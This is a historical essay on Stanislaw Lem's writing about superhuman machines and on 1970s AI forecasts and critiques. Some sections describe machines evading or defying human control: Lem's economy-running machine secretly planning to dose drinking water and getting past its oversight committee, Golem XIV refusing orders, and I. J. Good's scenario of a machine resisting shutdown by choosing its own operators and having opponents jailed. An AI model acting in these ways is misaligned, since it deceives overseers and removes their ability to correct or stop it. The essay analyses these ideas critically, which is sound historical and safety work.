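Stanislaw Lem (1921–2006), a Polish writer best known abroad for the novel *Solaris* (1961), came to the idea of superhuman machines through a worry that science was growing so fast it would run out of people to do the work. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a non-fiction book about the far future of technology, he suggested that machines smarter than their makers might solve this problem, and then asked whether people could stay in charge of them. In the 1970s he wrote fictional lectures given by a computer of this kind.

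### Running out of scientists

Lem began by noting that the number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century and that the number of scientists was doubling every ten. He reckoned that at that rate everybody on Earth would have to be a scientist in about fifty years, and the growth would then have to stop.

Lem's arithmetic was loose. Doubling every ten years for fifty years multiplies the number of scientists by only 32, so his date would have required about 100 million scientists in 1964, many times more than there were. He also predicted that the 100,000 journals of his day would become a million by 2000, though his own doubling time gives about 530,000. These errors affect the date but not the conclusion, since any steady doubling will eventually use up a limited population. He expected growth to slow within thirty to seventy years.

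Lem thought technology could draw on unused discoveries for another century or so after that, and then there would be a crisis. People would have to decide which research to drop, though nobody can tell in advance which will be useful. He compared science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. Someone who buys every ticket wins every prize, but someone who buys only half might win none. If the tickets are chosen at random, the chance of that is practically zero, so the comparison works only if the prizes are bunched together, as they might be if one neglected field held most of the important discoveries.

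Lem called this limit the "information barrier" and described it as a game between civilization and nature. A civilization loses if it gives up one field after another and becomes narrowly specialised, like a dinosaur with enormous jaws and few other abilities. It can draw by shutting itself inside an artificial world. To win, it must find a way to gain knowledge without limit.

Lem thought that building an army of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, since their number can't grow forever either. He wrote that discoveries doubled every thirty years while the number of scientists grew eightfold. If this relation held for machines, adding one artificial scientist for every human one would raise the rate of discovery by only about a quarter. Overcoming the crisis would require a different kind of science. Theories might evolve without any brain, much as species do, or people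 might build machines that think better than scientists.

### Building something cleverer than yourself

Lem took the idea of an "intelligence amplifier" from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Lem supposed that such a machine would multiply human intelligence about a hundredfold, as industrial machines do with human strength, which would give an IQ of 10,000. The number shows how far beyond human ability he was thinking, but it has no real meaning as a score, because intelligence tests rank people against each other and nobody exists to rank such a machine against.

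A designer faces an obvious difficulty in building something cleverer than himself. If he writes a program that specifies what the machine does, the program limits how clever the machine can be. Lem compared this to lifting yourself off the ground by your own hair. Good's self-improvement argument doesn't address this problem, because it starts with a first ultraintelligent machine that already exists.

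Lem argued that the designer doesn't need to understand the machine. A man can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the equations for his muscles and nerves. Lem also described an experiment in which researchers fed powdered iron to single-celled animals in a tank and steered them with a magnetic field. They had built a controllable system out of parts they could not have designed. An amplifier could be a similar "black box", a device whose users know its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between.

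People already used many devices they didn't understand, but someone in society understood each one. Lem expected cybernetics to produce machines that nobody understood at all. Today's large neural networks come close, since nobody can fully explain how one arrives at an answer.

Lem had no method for making such a box. He doubted that anyone could copy evolution, because a technical version would probably take at least hundreds of thousands of years. He could only argue that the task must be possible, because the human brain exists and nobody designed it.

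### Control without understanding

Lem worried more about a machine that does its job than about one that revolts. He dismissed the idea of a machine revolt as a modern version of a medieval superstition, writing that "no Intelligence Amplifier will turn into an Electronic Antichrist".

Lem imagined a black box that runs a country's economy to keep living standards high. It forecasts that population growth will lower them. It also learns of a harmless chemical that reduces fertility, and decides to add it to the drinking water without telling anyone, because people who knew would drink from wells and rivers instead. Lem then supposed that the designers had foreseen this and made the machine announce every change it plans, with a committee of human advisers able to stop it. The committee vetoes the chemical.

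The machine keeps looking for ways to slow population growth. It finds that growth is slower where people take a certain medicine for tooth decay, so it promotes the medicine. The committee tests the medicine on animals, sees no effect on fertility and raises no objection. But the medicine causes a genetic mutation that lowers fertility when combined with another mutation, caused by a popular baldness remedy that laboratory animals don't take. The machine has only found a correlation that helps it reach its goal. It has no information about genes, so it has not hidden anything from the committee.

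Lem's argument is stronger than the one Vinge later made about a superhuman prisoner, which works only if the machine wants to escape. Lem's machine doesn't want to deceive or rule. The committee overseeing it fails because it can't trace the consequences of what it approves. Stopping the machine more often wouldn't help, since a machine that people constantly overrule can't regulate anything. Lem thought that after a century, prosperity might turn out to have come with a short tail on every sixth child, or with a general decline in intelligence, because clever people are harder to regulate.

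He also had political objections to letting machines rule. A society's goals change, and the machine's might not change with them. A regulator also gives each part of a system only the information that part needs, whereas citizens want to know how the whole works. Lem concluded that people should use such machines to model society and answer difficult questions, but that decisions "should always remain in human hands".

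This conclusion doesn't solve the problem Lem raised. The committee in his example already had the final say, and it approved the medicine. If people depend on a machine's advice and cannot check it, it matters little whether the machine gives orders or recommendations. Lem's rule would give people some protection when they understand a question well enough to reject a bad answer, but the amplifier was meant for questions they don't understand.

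### The strategist that lost interest in war

Lem returned to the subject in the 1970s with *Golem XIV*, a book of fictional lectures by a military supercomputer. The first lecture came out in Polish in 1973, according to Telltale Books' *Golem's Inaugural Lecture—About Man Threefold*. The other followed in August 1981, in an edition that completed the work, according to Telltale Books' *Lecture XLIII—About Itself*.

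In the English version, part of Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tells the story in a foreword. After the nuclear and missile races, the Pentagon starts a race in strategic thinking. It wants a computer that can plan for the whole country, and it spends ever larger sums because it assumes the Soviet Union is secretly building one too. When Soviet scientists deny this, the Pentagon takes the denial as further proof.

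In Lem's story, engineers design each generation of computers themselves for decades. Just after 2000 they let a national computer network breed new designs at night, when few people use it, and it produces sixty-five generations in about ten years. In 1964 Lem had thought this kind of technical evolution would take far too long. In a hostile second introduction, written on the Pentagon's behalf, the builders say they always knew that a lesser mind cannot assemble a greater one, so they had to make an embryo that would develop by itself. They compare this to uranium, in which a chain reaction dies out below a certain mass and sustains itself above it. Past the threshold, Golem turned "from a builder's machine into its own builder" without telling anyone. The story therefore combines two ideas that von Neumann and Good had treated separately. Blind variation produces the early generations,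 and then an intelligent machine redesigns itself.

The builders try to guarantee obedience by building loyalty to the Constitution and the President into the machines' structure, as evolution built in the sexual urge, rather than teaching ethics as a subject that a student might reject. A professor named Patch warns that a sufficiently advanced machine could still question every value its makers gave it and find a roundabout way past any command it couldn't disobey directly. The economic machine in *Summa Technologiae* gets around its committee in much the same way, though unknowingly.

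In Lem's story, the military computer Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and insults three members of a Senate commission. The military dismantles it. Golem XIII is defective. Golem XIV, whose name stands for "General Operator, Longrange, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling", tells a group of experts that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and threats don't change its mind. Another machine explains that geopolitics is trivial compared with the question of what exists. By then the government has spent $276 billion on machines that turned out to be interested in philosophy instead of military strategy. It lends Golem XIV permanently to MIT, where it gives its lectures.

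According to the foreword, such machines are no threat to humanity because they have no interest in power. Lem had good reason to doubt that a machine would share human ambitions, since it has no evolutionary past like ours. But the plot suggests a different motive for seeking power, since even a machine that cares only about philosophy has a reason to care who controls its building and electricity. Somebody in the Pentagon orders soldiers to demolish Golem XIV, and it survives because the guards refuse to let them in.

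### Orders of intelligence

Golem's opening lecture is about humanity. It argues that evolution was never directed at making better organisms, because the genetic code survives by being copied and any body that passes it on is good enough. Golem therefore thinks the best engineering came first, when microscopic organisms evolved to live on sunlight and had to use it without waste. It considers larger animals clumsy assemblies of pumps and levers. In its account, intelligence began as a fix for bodies that had become too complicated to run without central control, and it had to take over when our ancestors lost the instincts that guide other animals.

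Golem then turns to the future, saying that there is "not Intelligence, but Intelligences of different orders". It argues that each mind has limits it cannot see. A traveller can go round the Earth for ever without meeting an edge, and only somebody looking from outside the surface can see that it is finite. In the same way, Golem says, people can keep thinking without noticing that they are going in circles, and only a higher intelligence can see the limits of their thought. Golem includes itself in this argument. It is a few levels above humans and doesn't know whether there is a highest level. Known physics sets a maximum, but Golem wonders whether a mind could change even that.

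Golem predicts that people will master the genetic code within a century, use it to build much more than living things, and then face a choice. They can accept only the results of what higher minds discover, because the knowledge itself will not fit into a human brain. They would then be like children who never grow up. The alternative is to keep up by ceasing to be human. Golem rules out modest intelligence amplification as a compromise, because a more efficient brain would still have too narrow a horizon.

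The later lecture, on Golem itself, develops the idea of barriers between levels of mind. Golem cannot follow the thoughts of a mind on the next level up, just as people cannot follow Golem's. According to the encyclopedia article *Golem XIV*, the machine has paused its own growth so that it can still talk to people, and will lose contact with them if it rises much further. Lem's version falls between Campbell's view and van Vogt's, since growth has no final stage but does have gaps across which conversation fails. This makes the unpredictability claim relative, because each mind has its own point beyond which it can't see, and a rising machine may meet many such points.

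Golem's account depends on the gaps being real, which the lectures support mainly with comparisons. The comparison to a traveller on the globe shows that a limit can be invisible from inside, but not that the human mind has such a limit, or that writing, mathematics and machines can't extend the mind beyond it.

Honest Annie ("Annie" is short for "annihilator"), a more powerful computer of a different design, is the theory's most extreme case. After her builders educate her for nine months, she stops answering anyone. They are suspected of sabotage, because nobody can tell from outside whether she has outgrown people or broken down. Golem makes some kind of wordless contact with Annie, but she remains a puzzle to it too. At the end of the book Golem also falls silent, and the people at MIT can only guess why.

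### How Lem wrote a superhuman lecturer

Lem faced Campbell's objection that no human author can write superhuman thought. He had the machine lecture for dozens of pages rather than keeping it offstage.

Lem could do this because Golem is speaking to people and has to simplify. Golem says that talking to humans is like "giving birth to a leviathan through the eye of a needle", and that a leviathan small enough to get through looks like a flea. It also uses parables that it says it doesn't need. The story therefore leads readers to expect a lecture that sounds like something a person could have written.

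The supporting documents suggest that Golem's mind is much larger than its lectures show. The MIT scientist explains that most of what Golem said is unfit for publication because only specialists, or no living person, could understand it. Visitors receive a set of instructions, which Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon* reprints in part. Golem thinks more than a million times as fast as a person and can prepare an hour's talk in a few seconds. Dials in the lecture room show how much of the machine is taking part, usually between a hundredth and a tenth. In its early months, Golem would suddenly become too difficult to follow, which the staff called its "escape". It can also model the people it talks to well enough to predict what they will say. Human witnesses describe all this, and Lem could write their voices without difficulty. They disagree about what Golem wants and whether people interest it at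 all.

Lem also removed the need for a superhuman character. In *Lem's Opinion*, he recalled concluding, while writing the lecture, that a brain can exist without a personality. Golem can adopt any personality, but each one would restrict its mind. Lem therefore didn't have to invent motives that no human has had. A lecture also needs no plot, so Campbell's worry about heroes whom nobody can oppose doesn't arise.

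These devices do not refute Campbell, because Lem himself thought of every argument in the lectures. He said that many of Golem's views on the accidental origin of humanity were his own, stated with more emphasis and pathos, though he did not share its opinion that human emotions are redundant. A human reader can also find faults in the arguments. Golem ranks an alga above an eagle because the alga lives directly on sunlight, while the eagle eats mice that eat plants. Yet Golem has also said that nature tests organisms only on whether they pass on their genes, and the eagle passes that test. Golem has to adopt photosynthesis as the standard to rank them, and a reader may reasonably question that choice.

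The text can never prove that Golem is superhuman, because a defender could excuse any mistake by saying that Golem had to leave out the better argument. Golem's reasoning remains that of a very clever and well-read man, but Lem convincingly describes what it would be like to be taught by a superhuman mind, including the teacher's boredom and irritation.

### Translations and possible influence

Americans who read only English could not have read either of Lem's works by January 1983, when Vinge's *Omni* essay appeared. Author Wars' *Golem's Inaugural Lecture—About Man Threefold* dates Marc E. Heine's English translation of the lecture to 1984. A paperback followed in October 1985, and FictionDB's *Imaginary Magnitude* quotes a review from *Time*. Novelists of the mid-1980s could therefore easily have come across it.

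*Summa Technologiae* took much longer to reach English readers. Rothfork's *Lem*, a discussion of one of the novels, told them that the book was untranslated. Joanna Zylinska's full translation came out only in 2013, nearly half a century after the original and twenty years after Vinge's NASA paper. According to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, the book also made little impression in Poland, and Lem was still complaining about this some thirty years later.

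The dates don't rule out Lem's influence on American writers, who could have heard about the books from someone or read them in another language. But influence isn't needed to explain the similarities. Lem's sources were largely available in English, so writers on both sides of the Iron Curtain could start from the same few ideas and reach similar conclusions separately. Lem credited Ashby with the amplifier, and the foreword to *Golem XIV* traces machines that program themselves to von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics.

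### What scholars make of Lem

Most of the scholars Zylinska cites in her introduction to Lem's book are more interested in evolution than in a coming singularity. The biophysicist Peter Butko, writing in 2006, called the book a philosophical discourse on evolution in the widest sense, from life to science and civilization. N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar, finds in Lem's work a conflict between the conscious mind and the genetic program underneath it, which is close to what Golem says about the brain and the code.

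The Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski comes closer to the arguments of Good and Vinge. He points out that Lem did not assume that more intelligence automatically brings a greater ability to design things, while Good's argument needs something like that assumption at every step. He also finds a weakness in Lem's belief that reason will develop without limit, surpassing human intelligence and heading in an unknown and possibly fatal direction. He thinks traditional theology handles the end of the world better, and that Lem, a thoroughly secular writer, kept using physics to imagine ways of reaching transcendence. People have similarly complained that the singularity is a religious hope expressed in technical language.

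Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* compares Lem with present-day futurists and states the lesson that technological civilization can avoid decay only if humans become obsolete in some form. Lem was less definite in his chapter on thinking machines, where he wrote that the end of exponential growth need not mean the fall of civilization and that nobody intended to replace humanity with machines. The lesson better fits the crossroads Golem describes, but Golem is a character with whom Lem sometimes disagreed.

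*Summa Technologiae* ends its discussion of ruling machines with a rule about human control, while *Golem XIV* has no such rule and ends with a machine that has stopped answering. Hayles (1986), in *Space for Writing*, offers one explanation for this difference. She describes a division in Lem's work between essays that aim for firm, rational conclusions and fiction that he wrote with little planning, not knowing what would happen next.

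That ending only loosely parallels Lem's own career, since he went on publishing novels for several years after 1981 before he gave up fiction and wrote only essays. Brázda (2021), in *Kybernétův skeptický stín*, collects the possible reasons he gave it up.

Lem's opinion of *Summa Technologiae* varied. Antikythera's *Existential Technologies* quotes him calling it "a dreadful text full of showing off". In a 1992 interview that Gizmodo quotes, he considered it "a remarkably successful book" because so much of it had come true. He attributed this to his assumption that engineers would find their best ideas in biology. The success of artificial neural networks since then supports that assumption, although they imitate the brain only loosely.

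## AI researchers' public predictions in the 1970s

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) presented readers of *Life* with the idea of a machine that outgrows its makers. The article appeared on November 20, 1970, three years before Lem published Golem's first lecture. Darrach reported that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with ordinary human intelligence within eight years. Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT who later wrote an afterword to Vinge's novella "True Names", denied having made the prediction. Other scientists publicly made similar forecasts later in the decade, but in a 1972 poll of specialists, most expected such a machine to take more than twenty years.

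### Minsky in *Life*

The journalist Darrach was writing about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. According to his article, Minsky told him that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would understand Shakespeare and know how to grease a car, and it could joke, fight and "play office politics". It would then educate itself and reach the level of a genius in a few months, and a few months after that "its powers will be incalculable". Many other researchers told Darrach that this was too hopeful, often saying "give us 15 years", but all agreed that such a machine would come.

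Researchers at Project MAC, Minsky's laboratory, also gave Darrach a version of Good's self-improvement argument. They expected that soon after one computer could program another, a computer would be able to design and build a far more intelligent one, and so on without end. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." He also reported Minsky as saying that if computers took control, people would be lucky if the machines kept them as pets. Together, these remarks contain the self-improvement, unpredictability and displacement claims, twelve years before Vinge's essay in *Omni*.

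Darrach asked why people couldn't just unplug the machine. Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defense would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind, so they would have America at their mercy if it switched its system off. Both reasons apply even if the machine doesn't resist, which makes them harder to answer than stories about a robot that guards its own plug. But they assume that people will have kept no older system to fall back on.

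*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) collects the evidence against Darrach's article. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that AI researchers felt they were the victims of "outright lies", and that Minsky had written a long rebuttal denying the quotations. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the prediction "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the Shakey project, said that Darrach never saw the robot do anything because the staff were changing computers during his visit. Yet the article opens with an eyewitness account of Shakey rolling down a corridor and pushing a block off a platform. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that with the right equipment Shakey could explore the moon alone for months.

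This makes the dates unusable as evidence of what Minsky believed. His denial is imperfect evidence too. In the 1997 interview, he said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years" of hard work. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, and McCarthy gave reporters a range of five to 500 years in 1977.

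The rest of the reported prediction is closer to what Minsky had said elsewhere. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. So he probably did expect machines to overtake people, but over decades.

### What the specialists expected

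Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, had been a wartime colleague of Turing and Good. His paper *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature* on February 23, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They were asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the level of an adult human. They were also asked about industrial spin-offs and what AI and brain research might contribute to each other.

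| Years until adult human level | Share of answers | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% | by 1992 |
| 20 to 50 | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| more than 50 | 42% | after 2022 |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, and the largest group chose the longest period offered. Darrach may have been right to report unanimous confidence, since he said only that everyone thought the machine would come. McCarthy took this position in a May 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that it would "ultimately be possible" to make machines that could do any intellectual task humans can do, but faster and more reliably.

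Muehlhauser notes that the poll doesn't seem to have recorded how confident people were. Someone who was sure the machine would take sixty years could therefore have ticked the same box as someone who gave it a 40 percent chance of arriving within twenty. Michie wrote that such forecasts lacked an objective basis, so he could only record opinions.

The 1972 poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". The question gave no date, and respondents could interpret "substantial" in many ways. Most respondents also thought that success in the field would enrich human culture.

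The second survey of 1973, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), examined plausible applications of AI and their possible effects on society. Four researchers, two from the aerospace company Lockheed and two from the institute that built Shakey, conducted it using the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation had invented for long-range forecasting. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and can then revise their own. This helps them notice things they have overlooked, but it also makes their answers more alike, so a one-off poll like Michie's is better at showing how much they disagree.

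Firschein and colleagues presented their study at the field's main international conference that year. According to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), the conference also included three sessions on the funding, applications and impact of AI.

Some researchers were already discussing what might go wrong. In June 1972 a working party met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, to consider how computer networks might develop. Michie reported that the group expected telephones, electricity, police, banks and hospitals to become parts of one connected system that would eventually use AI to plan and decide. People in cities could then come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. The group's remedies included auditing programs, and writing programs that explain other programs or teach people how to use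 intelligent systems. Lem had described the same danger in 1964, but his only remedy was to leave the final decision to people.

Confidence fell soon afterwards. Danny Hillis, who later co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation, arrived at MIT as a student in 1974 and found the AI laboratory growing explosively. When he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder and the simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that". Muehlhauser concluded that after about 1973 few experts thought human-level AI might arrive within a few decades. Only three of the 65 published forecasts he examined came from the years 1971 to 1992.

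### Good on safeguards and the off switch

I. J. Good continued to publish predicted dates. Muehlhauser found that in 1962 Good had guessed that an explosion in science would come in 1978, at a cost of around half a billion dollars, once a machine could improve its own design. In 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, a wait of 24 years compared with 16 in his earlier guess.

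The later date comes from Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), which sorts computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come. Most of the applications he discussed were less dramatic, though they included a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries. He mainly wanted people to prepare for the ultraintelligent machine. Even if there was only a small chance of its arriving soon, he wrote, "the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to think about them. He called for an association to study it and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

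This reasoning has the same form as his calculation in megakeynes, in which a huge prize justified spending £100 million on a tiny chance of success. It works much better here because discussion costs little, does little harm if the machine never arrives, and is worth having whether the machine turns out to be good or bad.

The hoped-for association did not exist by 1980. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not start until 2000, and governments began to set up AI safety institutes in 2023.

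In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good explained why people might be unable to switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and eventually jailed or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", "just as we should with politicians".

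An ordinary adviser might suggest any of the early steps in this story, and a government might accept each one for good reasons, which makes the story more plausible than an open revolt. But Good's machine has to want to stay switched on, and he did not explain why it would. Minsky's two reasons in *Life* don't require the machine to want anything. Vinge's 1993 example of a prisoner who gives his keepers helpful advice is very similar to Good's machine and has the same gap.

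Good also considered what would be lost if machines replaced people. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, their society might be complex and interesting, but there would be nobody there to be interested, and it would be "only a zombie world". He gave such a world a value of zero, which he thought better than the negative value of many past human societies, where most people had lived in misery. The comparison is fair only for the worst societies in history. If people have a reasonable chance of building a society worth living in, replacing them with zombies would end that chance.

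In 1982 Good returned to the question of how to make a machine ethical. He observed that after 2,500 years the problems of philosophy were "nowhere near solution", and asked whether people had to solve them first. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine and then asking it to solve them. This approach has the same weakness as his 1965 condition that the machine should explain how to control it, because the builders would have to trust its answer on ethics before knowing whether its ethics were good. The approach might still help if the answer were easier to check than to find, as many mathematical proofs are, but philosophers have never agreed on how to check answers to philosophical problems.

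### Brain-sized computers in *Time* and *Analog*

In 1978, *Time* published *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay by Robert Jastrow, an astronomer who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. Jastrow predicted that in "another 15 years or so" people would "see the computer as an emergent form of life", and that in the 1990s the reasoning power of silicon would "begin to match that of the human brain".

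Jastrow's main reason was the growth of computer power, which had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946, while human intelligence was changing slowly, if at all. He also expected engineers to give computers drives where these were useful, as evolution had done for people. His example was the draughts program of Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, who supposedly gave it "the will to win" by making it look further ahead whenever it was losing. Calling this search rule a will adds nothing to the description. Jastrow also reported that the program had beaten a champion, whereas Michie put it at the level of a good county player.

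Tenfold growth every eight years multiplies computer power by about 75 in fifteen years. Whether that would be enough depended on how far computers fell short of the brain at the start, which Hans Moravec tried to measure. He was then a graduate student at Stanford, working on a vehicle that used a television camera to steer around obstacles. His program needed several minutes of computing for each picture, and he came to believe that AI researchers were struggling mainly because their computers were far too slow. He made this case in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1976), which the science-fiction magazine *Analog* printed in 1979.

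Moravec made the comparison in two ways, using as his standard the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. He started with vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture with a million dots. From the thickness of the visual cortex, he estimated that it performs about a thousand simple operations on each picture, such as finding edges, and he assumed ten pictures a second. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for just one, so the gap was

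10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

He then allowed for the fact that a program can skip parts of a picture, which reduced the gap to roughly 100,000.

His other measure came from information theory. If a machine can go from its present state to any of N equally likely next states, and the step takes t seconds, he defined its computing power as

(log₂ N) / t bits per second

A PDP-10 executed one of about 2^27 combinations of instruction and memory location every microsecond, which gives 27 million bits a second, or about 8.5 million after corrections. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that can each fire or not fire a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The brain's rate is between one and five million times the PDP-10's, depending on which PDP-10 figure is used, and he rounded the ratio to a million.

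The agreement between the two results is weak confirmation of either, because the information measure is a poor one. It counts how many things a system could do next, whether or not any of them is useful. A box of 40 billion coins, each flipped a thousand times a second, would get the same score as a brain. The estimate from vision is better because it starts with a job that brains do. Its weakness is that it assumes the cortex, which nobody understood well, works like the much simpler retina.

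Moravec used computer prices to estimate when the gap would close. About $1,000 would buy a small computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them, and he needed a million to match a brain. Prices had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected them to fall a hundredfold in the next five, as manufacturers put microprocessors into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars would therefore buy the computing power of a brain in about ten years, between 1986 and 1988, rather than in fifteen years at the old rate. He supposed that software would keep pace, partly because "big computers are great programming aids", and that after another fifteen years the same computing power would cost no more than a pocket calculator.

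Moravec then described what such machines would do, and his account comes closer to Vinge's singularity than anything else AI researchers published in the decade. The machines could work as engineers and programmers and improve their own hardware and software, so that each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last. Even if people made them kind, he wrote, "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed". Machines could operate in space without air, gravity or decorated living quarters, so communities with more machines and fewer people would expand faster, until the proportion of people in the solar system approached zero.

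Moravec did not think this was a reason to hold back. He argued that a virus, an asteroid or a dying sun would sooner or later threaten any civilization, and that more capable descendants would cope better. He called slowing down "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide". The argument works only for readers who count machines as descendants, as Moravec did because they would inherit human culture. The survival of robots would do little for someone who wants human beings to survive.

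Moravec suggested that people who wanted to keep up with intelligent machines could move their minds into one. In his thought experiment, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, examines a clump of about 100 neurons, and writes a program that behaves the same way. It then connects the program to the surrounding brain in place of the clump. The patient can press a button to switch between the two and should notice no difference. The surgeon repeats this with each clump until the whole mind runs on the computer. The patient could then think a thousand times faster, make backup copies and merge memories with other people. This is an extreme form of intelligence amplification, and Moravec thought that people would borrow so many of each other's skills that individuality would gradually wear away, leaving a single "community mind".

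Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, made a similar forecast, without calculations, in McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979). He told her that once artificial intelligences began to get smart, they would very quickly become very smart, and that people would find it hard to keep something a million times smarter than themselves as a slave. He imagined a person asking two such machines what they were talking about. Before the person finished the question, the machines would have said more to each other than all the people who ever lived, and they could only answer "things in general". Lem's Golem has similar difficulty explaining itself to its visitors. Fredkin's example mostly shows a difference in speed, though, and a person who couldn't follow the conversation might still understand a good summary.

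### Dreyfus, Lighthill and Weizenbaum

The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the whole approach in a paper for RAND (1965) and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In the paper, he argued that early successes had misled researchers, who believed that intelligent activities differed only in complexity, so that a program that managed an easy one was a first step towards the rest. He thought that people rely on abilities that this kind of program leaves out, such as sensing that something in the background matters without examining everything in turn, recognizing what is essential, and tolerating ambiguity.

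In *Life*, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert unintentionally showed how much explanation a computer needs to understand simple language. He and Minsky were trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and he said it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. A child doesn't need those instructions, and Dreyfus doubted that any number of pages would be enough for a computer, because each fact about the world depends on many others. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* quoted him as saying that the aspects of human thought are so interrelated that one cannot substitute "an abstractable web of explicit beliefs" for everyday practice.

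Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's paper to be weak but was impressed by it. He judged it largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. That slip matters a great deal now because today's AI systems run on digital computers but learn from examples, without anyone writing out their beliefs. Their success is consistent with Dreyfus's objection to the old methods but contradicts his broader claim about computers. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been more careful in 1961. He suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of parts work together and no single part does an easily described job.

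The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains a survey of AI that the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council, with replies from four researchers, including Sutherland and Michie. Lighthill found that AI had not delivered what its founders had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply until no search can cover them. With ten options at each step, a plan of five steps has 100,000 versions and a plan of twenty steps has 10^20. A program that works on a simple laboratory problem can therefore fail completely on a slightly larger one. The British government relied on the report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

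Michie agreed that the combinatorial explosion was a fundamental obstacle for the field, but he thought that knowledge could overcome it. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that identifies chemicals from laboratory measurements. For one ether, more than 11 million arrangements of the atoms are possible. DENDRAL cut these to 22,366 by applying what chemists know about stable molecules to one set of measurements, and a single further fact from another instrument left only one. This answered the problem for chemistry but left open where a program would get the knowledge for everything else, which was Dreyfus's point.

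Joseph Weizenbaum, who taught computing at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do some jobs even if they can, because those jobs call for judgment that comes from living a human life. Psychotherapy was one of his examples. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. Meanwhile Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst at Stanford whom Darrach also described, was building a computer psychiatrist in earnest. Weizenbaum also criticised his colleagues for rarely asking what their work would do to people. That was unfair to some of them, since the working party at Villa Serbelloni had asked that question, and by Darrach's account Minsky had warned the Pentagon repeatedly.

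### The forecasts up to 2026

Nearly all the published dates were too early.

| Forecast | Expected date | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Average human intelligence (Minsky, according to Darrach) | 1973 to 1978 | Chess programs of good amateur strength |
| The same (other researchers in *Life*) | about 1985 | Expert systems, which gave advice in one narrow field |
| A brain's computing power for $1 million (Moravec) | 1986 to 1988 | Supercomputers still hundreds of times too slow by his estimate |
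| An ultraintelligent machine (Good) | 1984 to 2004 | A world-champion chess computer that could do nothing else |
| Adult human intelligence (middle answer in Michie's poll) | 1992 to 2022 | Chatbots that could discuss almost any subject |

The poll was the most accurate prediction, and the 42 percent who said more than fifty years were closer than anyone who gave an interview. The list of tests attributed to Minsky also shows why it is hard to fix a date for human-level AI even now. People still grease cars, but the leading AI systems of 2026 can explain Shakespeare and tell a joke, and they write programs better than most adults.

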